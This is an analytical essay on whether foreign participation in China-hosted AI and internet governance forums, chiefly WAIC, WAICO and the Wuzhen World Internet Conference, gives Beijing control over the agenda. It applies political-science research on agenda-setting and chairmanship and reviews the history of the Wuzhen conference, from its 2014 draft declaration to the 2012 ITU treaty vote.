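# Does joining Chinese-hosted AI forums and Chinese-founded AI bodies hand Beijing the agenda?

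## The worry about host control

China has held the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai every year since 2018. The conference now includes a diplomatic gathering, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. At the 2025 conference, China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Shanghai, and 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Some analysts worry that foreigners who take part in either one help Beijing decide how the world talks about governing AI.

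A European ministry or a Californian AI laboratory invited to Shanghai can send people or decline. If it sends people, it may also have to decide whether to endorse the declaration that the organizers publish at the end. The ministry's government could also join WAICO, which a laboratory cannot do. For most of the West, joining is so far theoretical. No G7 or EU state was among the founders when Anna Sytnik reviewed the membership in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority") after the September 2026 summit of BRICS, a group of eleven emerging economies. Sytnik, a Russian analyst who sits on a BRICS expert council, asks much the same question as Western officials who worry about the invitation: will the organization turn the developing world's majority in numbers into a technological one, or merely widen the space for Chinese influence?

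### A forum and a treaty body

WAIC is a forum. The host draws up the programme, sends the invitations and publishes a declaration or plan at the end, whether or not the participants agreed to it. Guests have no seats or votes, but they also have no obligations and can skip this year's forum if they disliked last year's declaration.

WAICO is a treaty body. A member state signs and ratifies an agreement, pays dues and gets a vote in a council, while a permanent secretariat works year-round. Joining is in one way a larger concession than attending a forum, since membership lasts. But the host of a forum has more control over the text, because it need not follow rules that anyone else has signed. The founder of a treaty body is bound by such rules, but in exchange it gets a permanent institution.

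WAICO is also multilateral in the strict sense, meaning that only states govern it. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) recounts how American diplomats promoted a different model for the internet, multistakeholder governance, which includes companies, engineers and civil society groups alongside states. The choice of model determines who has the standing to raise an issue. Under multilateral rules, a laboratory that wants a topic discussed must first persuade a government to bring it up. The dispute over these two models also runs through the history of China's internet conference in Wuzhen.

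### Power before the vote

Agenda-setting means deciding which issues a body takes up, in what order and in whose words, before anyone votes or signs. The idea that this is a form of power in its own right owes much to the American political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. In 1962 they criticized their colleagues' usual method of studying power, which was to pick some contested decisions, see who got their way, and conclude that those people were powerful. Bachrach and Baratz thought this missed at least half of the matter, because a group can also use its influence to keep debate on "safe" questions, so that the issue that would hurt it never comes up for decision. They described this as a second face of power and used the term "nondecisions".

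A later critique, *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), faults the term for covering two different things: somebody covertly blocking an issue, and a general bias in habits and institutions that keeps the issue from arising without anyone acting. For example, a conference programme in Shanghai might have no session on police use of facial recognition. The organizers may have removed it, or nobody may have proposed it because the people who would have done so expected a refusal or had stayed away. Outsiders would see the same programme either way, so a missing topic is poor evidence of host control unless somebody can show how it went missing.

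Jonas Tallberg, a Swedish political scientist, made the idea more concrete by studying the presidency of the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states negotiate. Member governments take turns chairing most of the Council's meetings, for six months each. In *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency*, Tallberg (2003) argued that the presidency does bring influence, contrary to the received view, which a former head of the Council's legal service summed up as responsibility without power. He distinguished three things a presidency can do: put a new issue on the agenda (agenda-setting in a narrow sense), give more or less weight to issues already there (agenda-structuring), and keep an issue off (agenda exclusion).

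A chair does this mostly through routine powers. *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) lists the usual ones: setting the sequence and frequency of meetings and the order of business, granting the right to speak, conducting votes, summarizing results, and choosing whether to work from rival proposals or a single negotiating text. States hand over these powers because, with dozens of parties, the list of issues gets too long and everyone hides their bottom line, so talks can fail even when a deal exists that all would accept. Somebody has to cut the list and draft a compromise. Governments also confide in the chair, who ends up knowing better than anyone what each of them would settle for.

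Tallberg argues that the chair then uses that position to get the parties to a deal that leaves them better off than no deal, and to steer them towards whichever such deal it prefers. Delegates who report that a conference was useful may well be right, but the host may still have chosen which useful outcome they got.

Suppose the host country of a forty-state organization also supplies its staff. The annual meeting lasts two days, which is enough time for three of the eleven items members have proposed. The staff choose a training fund, a glossary of technical terms and a site for a shared computing centre, and they write the draft resolutions. The host wants the fund to favour its own universities, the glossary to follow its own usage and the centre to be built on its own soil. It loses all three votes by about 28 to 12, which makes it look weak. Yet it avoids a vote on what it most wanted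 to prevent, inspections of exported surveillance software. A group of members had proposed these inspections, but the staff filed the proposal under matters for further study. The next year there are again more proposals than the meeting has time for, so the staff could leave inspections off the agenda again.

### Why the drafting office matters

Members of that organization have equal votes, and those votes count, but members do not have an equal part in preparing decisions. Sytnik makes this point about WAICO itself, where each member has one vote in the council.

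Delegations vote yes or no on a text that somebody else has written, and if several versions would pass, the drafter chooses among them. The staff who draft also come to know the subject and the rules of procedure better than most delegations can. Tallberg observes that this knowledge isn't secret but takes a lot of resources to acquire, so a small delegation will tend to rely on the secretariat's paper. Secretariats have traditionally put their expertise at the chair's disposal.

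Control over room bookings can affect the agenda. In *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, Häge (2017) describes how one official from the presidency country works with the Council's own staff to divide meeting rooms and interpreters among the working parties. Together, the working parties request more than is available, so subjects without a room have to wait. Any member state can formally insist on adding an item, but members seldom find it worth the trouble because they accept that whoever organizes the work sets the timetable.

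Häge calls this scheduling power and distinguishes it from proposal-making power, the ability to tilt the content of a decision through compromise texts. A skewed text has visible losers, so proposal-making meets resistance that scheduling mostly avoids. In a note to the article, Häge says scheduling is close to what Tallberg calls structuring, but also includes leaving an issue out altogether.

### How good the evidence is

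In *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, Tallberg tested the theory on six negotiations under the German, Finnish, French, Swedish and Danish presidencies of 1999 to 2002. He reconstructed each one and asked whether it would have ended the same way with a different country in the chair. He concluded that presidencies did steer outcomes in their own favour, and a review of talks on security, trade and the environment suggested to him that chairs elsewhere do so too. He picked cases in which the presidency's view was at one end of the range, where influence is easier to see but harder to achieve. The successes are therefore good evidence that chairs can steer outcomes, but six selected cases cannot show how often they do.

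Häge measured how long Council working parties met on each policy area, month by month, from 1995 to 2014. In almost all areas, a considerable part of the variation coincided with changes in the country holding the presidency. He treats this as only modest support for the argument about scheduling, although the absence of such a pattern would have seriously weakened that argument. He had no reliable measure of what each presidency wanted, so he could not show that the extra hours went to its priorities. Most of the earlier studies he reviews find that the presidency has some influence on the content of decisions, though the effects look rather modest.

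The Lisbon Treaty later took the chair of leaders' summits and foreign ministers' meetings away from the rotating presidency. Vaznonytė (2018), in *Many Policies, Little Time*, coded forty presidency programmes from 1997 to 2017 and found that the presidency still kept some influence over the agenda and the resulting laws. Vaznonytė (2022), in *Entrepreneurs of Compromise*, also found that the rotating presidency still matters in running the Council's agenda.

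So chairs shape agendas, even in a body full of lawyers and suspicious rivals. That finding doesn't transfer directly to Shanghai, because every EU government gets a turn as chair, which softens the arrangement. Häge points out that a presidency can block an issue for six months at most, and Tallberg adds that governments indulge the current chair because they will soon want the same indulgence. Neither WAIC's venue nor WAICO's headquarters rotates. If the host also does the work of the chair, the EU results probably understate what the host could achieve over ten or twenty years.

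The host supplies the city and the building, the chair runs the meeting, and the secretariat writes the papers. At a forum, one government can do all three jobs, while in a treaty body they can fall to different people. The decision rule also matters. Tallberg argues that a chair has less room to shape a text that needs everyone's consent, because the text has to satisfy every party, and more room when a majority can pass it.

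He also sets out a rival view from sociology, that chairs mostly try to be neutral because everyone expects it and because a chair who loses the parties' trust can no longer persuade them. The EU Council has this norm in writing, and presidencies often send one official to chair and another to speak for the country. How far organizers in Shanghai feel a similar obligation has to be judged from how they behave.

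### Three tests

Outsiders can rarely watch an agenda being set, so it helps to ask who holds the positions with the power to set it. Three questions cover most of the issue, and they apply to any forum or organization with a strong host.

Framing concerns who writes the first draft of a text, whose vocabulary it uses, and whether anyone else can change it before it comes out. Words such as "sovereignty" or "development divide" already favour some answers over others. Hosts normally write first drafts, but a host that publishes its draft without negotiating it, and then counts the audience as supporters, goes beyond that.

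Membership covers who sends invitations and who can admit or refuse new members. It also covers whether companies, researchers and civil society groups can raise issues themselves or only listen. A host can shape a discussion quite thoroughly by choosing who attends, without editing the text.

The secretariat question is who appoints and pays the permanent staff, and in which country they work. A body might recruit its officials from around the world but depend on the host for most of its budget. Their nationalities would then be a poor guide to whom they have to keep happy.

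These tests measure a host's opportunity to control the agenda. As Häge says of EU presidencies, having the power to schedule does not mean that a government uses it to push its own causes, and it takes evidence to show whether it does. A host might score highly on all three tests and still act with restraint. It might also have little formal power but get its way through money or technology that members want from it, which the tests would miss unless the money runs through the secretariat.

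### Going and staying away

Basu, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, argues that Beijing used to spread its influence in technology mainly by exporting equipment and the standards that came with it, but now also wants to rewrite the norms and institutions of AI governance around state control. Writing in May 2026, before WAICO existed, he thought it likely that China would use the organization to build a preliminary consensus and then take it to the United Nations to coordinate positions there. If he is right, a Western name on the guest list or under a declaration helps Beijing regardless of what the guest says, because it makes the consensus look wider than it is.

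The case for going starts with Basu's own point that the United States shaped the rules of the internet to reflect its values and benefit Western companies. The chairs Tallberg studied were German, Finnish and Danish. If every host tilts the agenda, that is no reason to single out Shanghai, and the practical question is how to counter the tilt. Only a government that takes part can table an item or withhold its consent. Häge notes that a presidency's compromise text holds only while the others find it fair or think a counter-offer hopeless. Only a participant can make that counter-offer.

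Much of this disagreement is about procedure. The argument for attending is good where participants can amend, object or propose, and where the host needs their agreement to issue a text. It is weak at a conference where the host announces a declaration from the stage, because guests cannot change the text and their attendance already implies support. The worry about host control is weaker where the host would go ahead without them. WAICO was founded without any G7 government, which suggests that Western absence does not stop such a project, though it may limit whom the project can claim to represent.

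Governments on friendlier terms with Beijing hedge too. Russia signed the founding agreement, and Sytnik advises Moscow to treat WAICO as one channel among several and to keep talking to the other AI powers.

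## The World Internet Conference, from Wuzhen forum to Beijing organization

The World Internet Conference (WIC) is four years older than the Shanghai AI conference, so foreign guests have had more chances to learn what taking part involves. It began in November 2014 in Wuzhen, a canal town near Shanghai. Its chief organizer was Lu Wei, then head of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The WIC was only a forum until July 2022, when it became a permanent organization with headquarters in Beijing, though without a treaty like WAICO's.

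### The 2014 draft declaration

The first conference ran from 19 to 21 November. At 11 p.m. on the second night, the organizers slipped a draft "Wuzhen Declaration" under the doors of delegates' hotel rooms and asked for any revisions by 8 a.m., according to Silicon Republic's *China slides internet declaration under conference attendees' hotel room doors*. Many guests had already checked out.

The Register's *Culture CLASH* (2014) reprinted the English text of the draft. Most of its nine points were uncontroversial, such as better connections for developing countries, cooperation against cybercrime and protection of children online. The second called for respecting the "Internet sovereignty of all countries", meaning each country's right to develop, use and govern the internet, and for refraining from using technological strength to violate the sovereignty of others. The preamble called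 for a governance system of "multilateralism, democracy and transparency", and the draft did not mention the rival multistakeholder model.

The organizers had also written the text as a statement by the guests. It began with what "participants in the Conference" acknowledged and continued in the first person plural, so any delegate who slept through the deadline would have been presented as one of its authors.

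Izumi Aizu, a civil society delegate from Tama University in Tokyo, wrote to the organizing committee that morning. The American internet governance scholar Milton Mueller passed the letter on to a mailing list (Mueller (2014), in *Community Statement Presented at Wuzhen Summit*). Aizu wrote that he had enjoyed the conference and agreed with its theme, but he called the deadline impossible and objected that the draft omitted both the multistakeholder approach and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He asked the committee to put his reservation on record.

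James Seng, an internet engineer, had been circulating a statement of internet principles that he wanted China's internet leaders to recognize. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, approved the wording two days before the conference opened (Cerf (2014), in *Statement to present at World Internet Conference @ Wuzhen*). Seng presented it on the last morning. A staff member told him the organizers were pleased to have it, and he heard from others that Lu had read it.

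The conference never adopted the declaration. Rachel Chang reported in Singapore's *Straits Times* (2014) that the organizers dropped it after overseas attendees revolted. Press coverage may also have contributed, since the technology site TechCrunch had obtained the draft and published a story dated 20 November that called it ridiculous. Amnesty International's *Tech companies must reject China's repressive internet rules* (2015) describes the episode as a failed attempt to get companies to sign. Amnesty adds that the Chinese government tried again in September 2015 to get written pledges from American technology firms.

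Chang also quotes Kuek Yu-Chuang, a vice-president of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. Kuek thought the meeting was a milestone because no solution to the internet's problems could be global without China. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar who was in Wuzhen, was more guarded in an online discussion with Bandurski and other China specialists. He thought China had decided it wanted more of a voice but had not yet worked out its answers to many detailed questions about the internet's future. He also thought its project appealed to many who found the Western "open internet" harmful or hypocritical.

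### Xi's definition of cyber sovereignty

Xi Jinping opened the second conference in person on 16 December 2015. In *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2015), he began by greeting the president of Pakistan and the prime ministers of Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. He also welcomed a UN under-secretary-general, the head of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum.

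China Daily (2015) summarized Xi's speech as four principles: respect for cyberspace sovereignty, peace and security, open cooperation, and good order. Xi explained the first as each country's right to choose its own path of internet development and model of regulation, and to take part in international governance as an equal (Earth and Space News, 2015). He based this on the UN Charter, arguing that sovereign equality covers every part of relations between states, including cyberspace (China-US Focus, *Chinese President Underscores Cyber Sovereignty, Rejects Internet Hegemony*, 2015). He also said that no country should pursue "cyber hegemony" or interfere in other countries' internal affairs (Capital FM, 2015).

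Cyber sovereignty combines two claims, and a government can accept one without the other. The first is that each state may regulate its internet as it likes, so outsiders have no standing to object to censorship. DW's *China defends national sovereignty in cyberspace* (2015) reported rights groups' complaint that China was only justifying its own controls. The second, aimed at American dominance, is that states should have an equal say in the rules. That claim had wide appeal two years after Edward Snowden revealed how extensively American intelligence agencies were monitoring the internet. Chang noted that democracies such as India were already considering filters of their own.

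In China Daily's *Internet sovereignty should be respected* (2015), Xi asks for a "multilateral, democratic, and transparent" system of governance, repeating a phrase from the draft that delegates had refused a year earlier. The organizers had needed the guests' consent in 2014 because the draft was supposed to be the guests' own statement. Xi needed no one's consent to give a speech, so guests who disagreed could walk out or complain to reporters but could not amend the text.

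Cendrowski (2015), in *China's Xi Spreads Censorship Ideals at Internet Conference*, reported that LinkedIn's chairman Reid Hoffman attended the conference, along with executives from Apple and Google's parent company Alphabet. Foreign arrivals got a free Chinese smartphone, and reporters at the event could open Facebook and other sites that China blocks.

### The dispute over ICANN's chief executive

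After the 2015 meeting, the WIC announced a high-level advisory committee to its organizing committee. One of the co-chairs was Fadi Chehadé, then chief executive of ICANN, which still worked under a contract with the US government. On 4 February 2016, Ted Cruz, then a Republican presidential candidate, wrote to him with James Lankford and another senator. CircleID's *Republican Presidential Candidate Upset With ICANN CEO* (2016) quotes them as "surprised and dismayed" that he had agreed to co-chair the committee for a conference run by the Chinese government.

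Chehadé replied two weeks later that attending a conference did not mean endorsing every view expressed there, and that ICANN could not ignore challenges to the multistakeholder model (ICANN (2016)). He argued that staying away to make a political point outside ICANN's mission would not have served the internet community.

This is a good defence of attending but a weaker one of co-chairing. Unlike a delegate, who can disown a speech he merely heard, a co-chair lends the host his name and his organization's standing for as long as he holds the title. The committee only gave advice, though, so Chehadé could hardly have used it to steer the WIC.

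Chehadé and the host also gave different accounts of his role so far. Cruz pointed out that Chehadé kept saying his first meeting would come later in 2016. Yet the state news agency Xinhua had reported on 17 December 2015 that the committee had already met in Wuzhen, with Chehadé and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, as co-chairs. In CircleID's *ICANN CEO Fadi Chehade Is Misleading the US Senate, Says Sen. Cruz* (2016), Cruz concludes that either the Chinese side had misreported its own conference or Chehadé was not being completely honest. If the Chinese report was wrong, the host had announced that Chehadé took part in a meeting he did not think had taken place. The senators were still asking for full answers that spring and gave ICANN a deadline of 7 April (internetnews.me (2016)).

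### Tim Cook and Sundar Pichai in 2017

Few top Western executives attended the World Internet Conference in 2016, but the chief executives of Apple, Google and Cisco all came in December 2017. The politics of the moment explain much of this variation, according to *China's World Internet Conference Struggles to Live Up to Its Name* (2018) from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Companies worried about looking either too close to Beijing or too distant from it.

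Apple's Tim Cook told the conference that its theme, "developing a digital economy for openness and shared benefits", was a vision his company shared. The China Project's *Global internet leaders kiss the ring in Wuzhen* (2017) reports that the *Washington Post* saw his remark as support for China's idea of an open internet at a time of record censorship, and that the nationalist newspaper *Global Times* cited Cook as evidence of a growing "consensus" on how to manage the internet.

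Cook endorsed the organizers' theme for the conference, which was bland enough for any company to endorse, and did not mention sovereignty. The host gained more from his endorsement than from the 2014 declaration, and did not have to ask anyone to sign anything. Sundar Pichai of Google made less news with his remarks, but reporters treated both men's attendance as the story.

Foreign companies did get something in return. DigiChina describes an annual closed-door session on cybersecurity policy, where foreign companies and governments raised concerns about the new Cybersecurity Law with a senior CAC official. They came away with some sense of how the regulator was thinking, which was probably worth more to the companies than anything on the main stage.

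Governments were more careful about whom they sent. The United States sent junior officers from its Beijing embassy or from Shanghai to avoid adding to the event's prestige. The European Commission sent mid-level teams, who documented the conference in detail and reported back. Russia and the Central Asian states sent senior delegations.

The Western turnout of 2017 did not last. In 2018, amid a trade dispute between the United States and China, the speaker list included only one person from Silicon Valley, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda. Bloomberg's *China's grand Internet vision rings hollow* (2018) described the conference as drifting from its founding purpose. The absences made the event somewhat less prestigious, but China still held it.

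### Documents without signatures

After 2014, the WIC mostly published outcome documents, meaning closing declarations, plans and statements, that did not need the participants' agreement.

The 2017 conference produced one text with foreign backers, an initiative on digital cooperation along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Officials presented it at a hastily convened press conference, where representatives of Egypt, Laos, Saudi Arabia, Serbia, Thailand, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates endorsed it. DigiChina calls it vague, with pledges on better connectivity and the free flow of data. This procedure was much safer for the organizers than the one they used in 2014, because they needed only willing governments, and everyone else could ignore the text without having to reject it.

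The World Internet Conference's *Fundamental Principles* (2019), a longer statement that the organizers issued in the WIC's own name, uses less of the language of control and puts more emphasis on fairness. It calls for all countries to help write the rules on an equal footing, whatever their size or wealth, and for developing countries to have more representation. It also calls for the international community to jointly manage the internet's basic resources and distribute them fairly. This last demand is the most consequential, since managing names and addresses is ICANN's job.

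Since 2017 the WIC has presented two "blue books" each year, one on the internet in China and one on the internet worldwide, according to a November 2026 report by the state broadcaster China Media Group. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies writes both. The 2026 world volume forecasts that AI will add 22.3 trillion dollars to the global economy by 2030 and warns of a new AI gap between countries, Taiwan's United Daily News reported. Delegations without their own researchers can use reports like these, which makes the reports a quiet way to define the problems under discussion.

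### The organization of 2022

The WIC became what it calls an international organization on 12 July 2022. It lists six founders (World Internet Conference, 2024). Five are Chinese: the national computer emergency response team (CNCERT), the China Internet Network Information Center, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhijiang Lab. The sixth is the GSMA, the global trade association of mobile network operators.

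The WIC has no membership category for states, although China has long argued that states should govern the internet. Its members are companies, institutions and individuals, which makes it closer to an industry association than to the body of states that "international organization" usually suggests. Its stated missions include dialogue among "multi-stakeholders", an idea whose absence Aizu complained about in 2014.

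A membership notice from the World Internet Conference (2024) lists the six founders as "initial members". Organizations with significant influence in the field can apply to become members or senior members, and well-known experts or officials can apply as individuals. Smaller companies from developing countries other than China have their own category, as do non-profits. Applying is voluntary, but the organization's Council decides whom to admit. At its sixth meeting, the Council adopted a list of new members that included a network of African parliamentarians registered in Tanzania (World Internet Conference (2024)).

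The WIC started with over 100 members from about 20 countries, and a later count is 190 from around 40. The benefits advertised in the notice are invitations to events, a part in committees and working groups, training, publicity, the right to use the membership title, and copies of the outcome documents. Voting is not among them. The General Assembly is the highest body but meets only once every five years. Between meetings, the Council runs the organization and a secretariat does the daily work.

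State and Party officials are at the top of the World Internet Conference. In October 2023, the organization listed Zhuang Rongwen, the minister in charge of the CAC, as its Chair (World Internet Conference (2023)). The Secretary-General was Ren Xianliang, a former deputy head of the CAC, who still held the post in November 2026. The Vice-Chair was Francis Gurry, an Australian who used to lead the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. Huang Kunming, head of the Communist Party's Publicity Department, was the main speaker from China's leadership at the inaugural ceremony (Xinhua, *World Internet Conference Inaugural Ceremony Held in Beijing* (2022)). The ITU's Secretary-General, Zhao Houlin, also gave the new body his support (World Internet Conference (2022)).

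About half of the thirty other people on the 2023 list were from outside China. They include Louis Pouzin and Werner Zorn, whom the WIC describes as fathers of the French and German internet, and David Farber, an American internet pioneer. Also on the list are Walter Fumy, who chaired a European standards committee on cybersecurity and data protection, and Paul Wilson, who ran APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Several of them would be welcome at any conference on the subject.

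David Bandurski, who directs the China Media Project, thinks the arrangement works that way. His *Taking China's Global Cyber Body to Task* (China Media Project, 2022), written the week the organization launched, predicts that the CAC would run the secretariat from within and that foreign experts would serve as "token supporters". He objects more fundamentally to cyber sovereignty because it moves rights from individuals to the state and so would excuse the Party's censorship and surveillance. He wanted outsiders to watch the organization closely and hold its members responsible for joining.

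The list of officers supports Bandurski's prediction for the top posts, since a serving minister chairs the WIC and a former colleague from the same regulator runs its secretariat. "Token" is harder to establish because it assumes that members have no effect. A retired engineer might join for the company of other engineers or because he thinks China should not develop its ideas without outside input. But the WIC's published rules give him no way to block a document he dislikes.

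### AI at Wuzhen

The WIC was already discussing AI in 2017, when it held a three-hour session with the American researcher Andrew Ng and the heads of half a dozen Chinese start-ups. The new organization has set up standing groups on AI, among them a committee whose leaders by mid-2025 included Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, and a University of Southampton academic who was also an expert on the UN's advisory body on AI (World Internet Conference, 2025).

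The leads of a separate programme on AI safety and governance included Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Lab and Jimena Viveros, another member of the UN body (World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025)). Another AI group had one co-lead from a Chinese state research institute and another, John Higgins, from the Global Digital Foundation. Its members included the American chipmaker AMD and the UK's national standards body, the British Standards Institution (World Internet Conference (2025)). These groups give foreigners more of a role than the early conferences did, because a co-lead can propose work and argue over a draft. How much of a foreign co-lead's input survives depends on the Chinese partner and the secretariat.

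The November 2026 summit drew about 1,800 people from 138 countries and regions. Its theme was open source and openness, and Premier Li Qiang opposed the creation of a "digital iron curtain" in his opening speech (Global Times' *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (2026)). Spain's second deputy prime minister, Yolanda Díaz, also spoke. Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026) quotes her as saying that the summit "showcases a way of common governance" and that "what we want is open-source and inclusive AI". She was far more senior than the European Commission note-takers of the early years, and state media used her much as they had used Cook.

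Openness is a cleverer theme than sovereignty was, because Chinese companies lead in openly released AI models and a conference that treats openness as the main issue in AI shows China at its best. Open models also have real benefits. Xinhua cites Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google scientist who built a farming adviser in Ugandan languages on Alibaba's Qwen because it handled the languages better and was cheaper and easier to adapt. Díaz may well have wanted to say what she said. But the theme leaves less room for other subjects, such as the restrictions on what the same models can output about Chinese politics.

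At the main forum, the WIC issued an initiative on open AI with 18 proposals under four headings: openness and development, security and trustworthiness, dialogue and governance, and mutual benefit and inclusion (Legal Daily, *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会闭幕*, 2026). It also published a report on the safety and governance of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. State news agency reporters Liu, Wu and Xu (2026) wrote in *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会闭幕* that the summit deliberated on and approved the organization's annual report and 2027 work plan, but that it released the AI initiative and the safety report. If their wording is exact, members voted on the annual report and work plan but not on the two AI documents, though some members may have helped to draft those beforehand in the working groups.

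Wuzhen has also become a place to promote WAICO, the newer organization in Shanghai. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展* ("Let AI move towards openness, let governance keep up with development"), quote the head of Nicaragua's telecommunications regulator, who praised WAICO as a platform for training and exchanging knowledge. Hu Naying, of a Chinese state research institute, suggested that bodies such as the ITU issue technical standards while Wuzhen gathers the parties and builds consensus. Basu expects WAICO to play a similar role. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's study group on security standards, told the same reporters that he hoped Wuzhen would do more to coordinate standards.

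### What the host controlled

The host has had nearly full control over the conference's framing. The organizers chose the themes, gave the keynote speeches to Chinese leaders and published the documents. Participants blocked a text once, in 2014, and only because it claimed to speak for them. The organizers withdrew it without rewriting it. Nobody has had the same chance since, because later texts appeared in the name of the WIC or of governments that had volunteered. This control over framing does not show that any of the texts changed how the internet works.

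The picture on membership is more mixed. The organizers chose whom to invite to the early conferences, and the Council now decides whom to admit. But companies, engineers and academics can join and take part in working groups, which they cannot do in a body made up of states. They could also stay away, as most of Silicon Valley did in 2018. Their absence made the conference look more provincial and reduced what Beijing could claim for it, but did not change the programme.

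Participants have had the least influence over the secretariat, which works in Beijing under a former CAC official. The CAC's minister was the organization's Chair. Gurry, as Vice-Chair, held the most senior post of any foreigner, but a vice-chair can only advise or object and does not hire the staff who write the drafts.

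## What Wuzhen changed in internet governance

A government can control a conference without influencing anything outside it. If the WIC has influenced the internet's rules, the evidence would be other governments using its phrases in texts they negotiate, China winning votes at the UN, states gaining control over names, addresses and standards, or foreign parliaments copying Chinese laws. Resemblance to China's positions wouldn't be enough to show this, because China was asking for most of these things well before the first WIC in November 2014, often together with Russia.

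### Attendance

Attendance at the conference has grown less than the number of countries represented. About 1,600 people attended in 2016, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Wuzhen promotes the Chinese Internet way* (2016). For the next year, China Daily (2017) reported the organizers' figure of more than 1,500 people from over 80 countries and regions. In 2024 the World Internet Conference still put the usual number of countries and regions at around 80. The 2026 conference had 1,800 guests from far more countries. Most of these totals come from the host, and they don't distinguish ministers from junior embassy officers.

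Seven national leaders attended the 2015 World Internet Conference (WIC) in Wuzhen, according to McKune and Ahmed's *The Contestation and Shaping of Cyber Norms Through China's Internet Sovereignty Agenda* (2018). Six came from countries that now belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a security bloc led by China and Russia, and all seven countries stood to gain from Chinese infrastructure projects. Ministers from Cuba, Bangladesh and Senegal spoke at a WIC side forum in Xi'an in July 2026, according to CRI Online's *2026 World Internet Conference Digital Silk Road Development Forum Opens in Xi'an* (2026).

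Business explains much of this. L'Identità's *La Cina scopre le carte* (2026) reported that the 2026 exhibition had 671 exhibitors from 54 countries and regions, and that the organizers announced 116 projects worth over 100 billion yuan. A telecommunications minister who wants a company to lay fibre-optic cable may have no strong view on who should run ICANN.

Company attendance has followed Chinese domestic politics as well as international politics. Shen Lu, in *Decoding China's World Internet Conference*, described the eighth conference, in 2021, as a place where the bosses of China's technology industry "used to gather". Beijing was cracking down on their companies that year.

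### Chinese phrases in other governments' texts

In a ten-year review, the World Internet Conference's *A Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace* claims that Xi's vision has grown from a Chinese initiative into "an international consensus". As evidence that others accept cyber sovereignty, it cites the following:

- reports of a UN group of government experts on information security
- the Goa Declaration of the BRICS countries
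- the SCO's Samarkand and New Delhi declarations
- an ASEAN-China initiative on the digital economy
- a China-Africa initiative on "a community with a shared future in cyberspace"

China belongs to BRICS and the SCO and was a party to both regional initiatives. Those texts show that China can get its phrases into documents it helps write, usually with governments that already agreed with it.

The UN expert group's reports are a useful test of Wuzhen's influence because American and European experts had to consent to them. But the group's 2013 report, issued a year before the first Wuzhen conference, already affirmed that state sovereignty applies to how states behave online and to the equipment on their territory. Western governments could accept this because it restates ordinary international law, and the same report also affirmed human rights. Accepting it did not commit them to the claim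 that outsiders may not criticize censorship.

The WIC also counts the EU's "technological sovereignty" and a Russian law on an independent national internet as signs of the principle's spread. The EU mostly uses the term to mean less dependence on foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, so the shared word "sovereignty" isn't evidence that the EU took the idea from Wuzhen.

"Cyber sovereignty" has no settled meaning. Chinese policymakers have yet to agree on a precise definition, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Cyber Sovereignty and the PRC’s Vision for Global Internet Governance*. China Daily's *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024), the fourth version of a Chinese statement of the theory, acknowledges that countries understand and practise it differently. A vague term is easier to get into a joint declaration, but a government that accepts it concedes less.

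The phrase "community with a shared future in cyberspace" has been adopted less widely. In the WIC's list, it appears in the title of only one document, the China-Africa initiative. China itself uses it constantly. In July 2026 China brought a position paper to the first plenary meeting of a new permanent UN body on information security. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the proposals as guided by that vision and as drawing on "international consensus, including the four global initiatives", which are Xi's own. The ministry also said that China had initiated the principle of cyber sovereignty and was now putting forward "digital sovereignty" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026)). Any member state can submit a paper, so the phrase's appearance in one doesn't mean that anyone else agreed to it.

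### The 2012 vote and New IP

China's best-documented success in internet governance came two years before the first Wuzhen conference. In December 2012, members of the UN's ITU met in Dubai to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Delegates had expected to discuss technical matters such as mobile roaming charges, but China, Russia and several Arab states pressed for a larger role for governments. The United States opposed giving any intergovernmental body a role in running the internet. In the end, 89 countries supported the revised treaty and 55 opposed it.

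*Cyber Sovereignty* (2022), by the political scientist Hulvey, tried to explain which countries voted which way. It measured how far each country's UN voting record was from the American one and divided the countries into thirds.

| UN voting record | For the treaty | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the United States ("liberal") | 7 | 42 |
| In between ("independent") | 35 | 9 |
| Furthest from the United States ("statist") | 47 | 2 |

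(The votes against add up to 53, two short of the overall total.) Countries in the middle third, such as Rwanda, Mozambique and Ethiopia, gave the treaty its majority. Dependence on trade with China and defence agreements with the United States made little difference. Countries with more Chinese digital projects were more likely to vote yes. Hulvey concludes that China won by presenting the treaty as a question of sovereignty, which matters to many non-authoritarian governments.

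The regression supports part of that. It shows that countries with a certain outlook voted for the treaty, but it cannot show that they needed China to tell them what the treaty meant. Most of them might have voted the same way if Russia or the Arab states had made the case alone. The measure also oddly places Russia, one of the treaty's main promoters, in the liberal third. And Beijing launched the Belt and Road programme only in 2013, so some of the digital projects may have followed from the friendly relations that the vote reflected.

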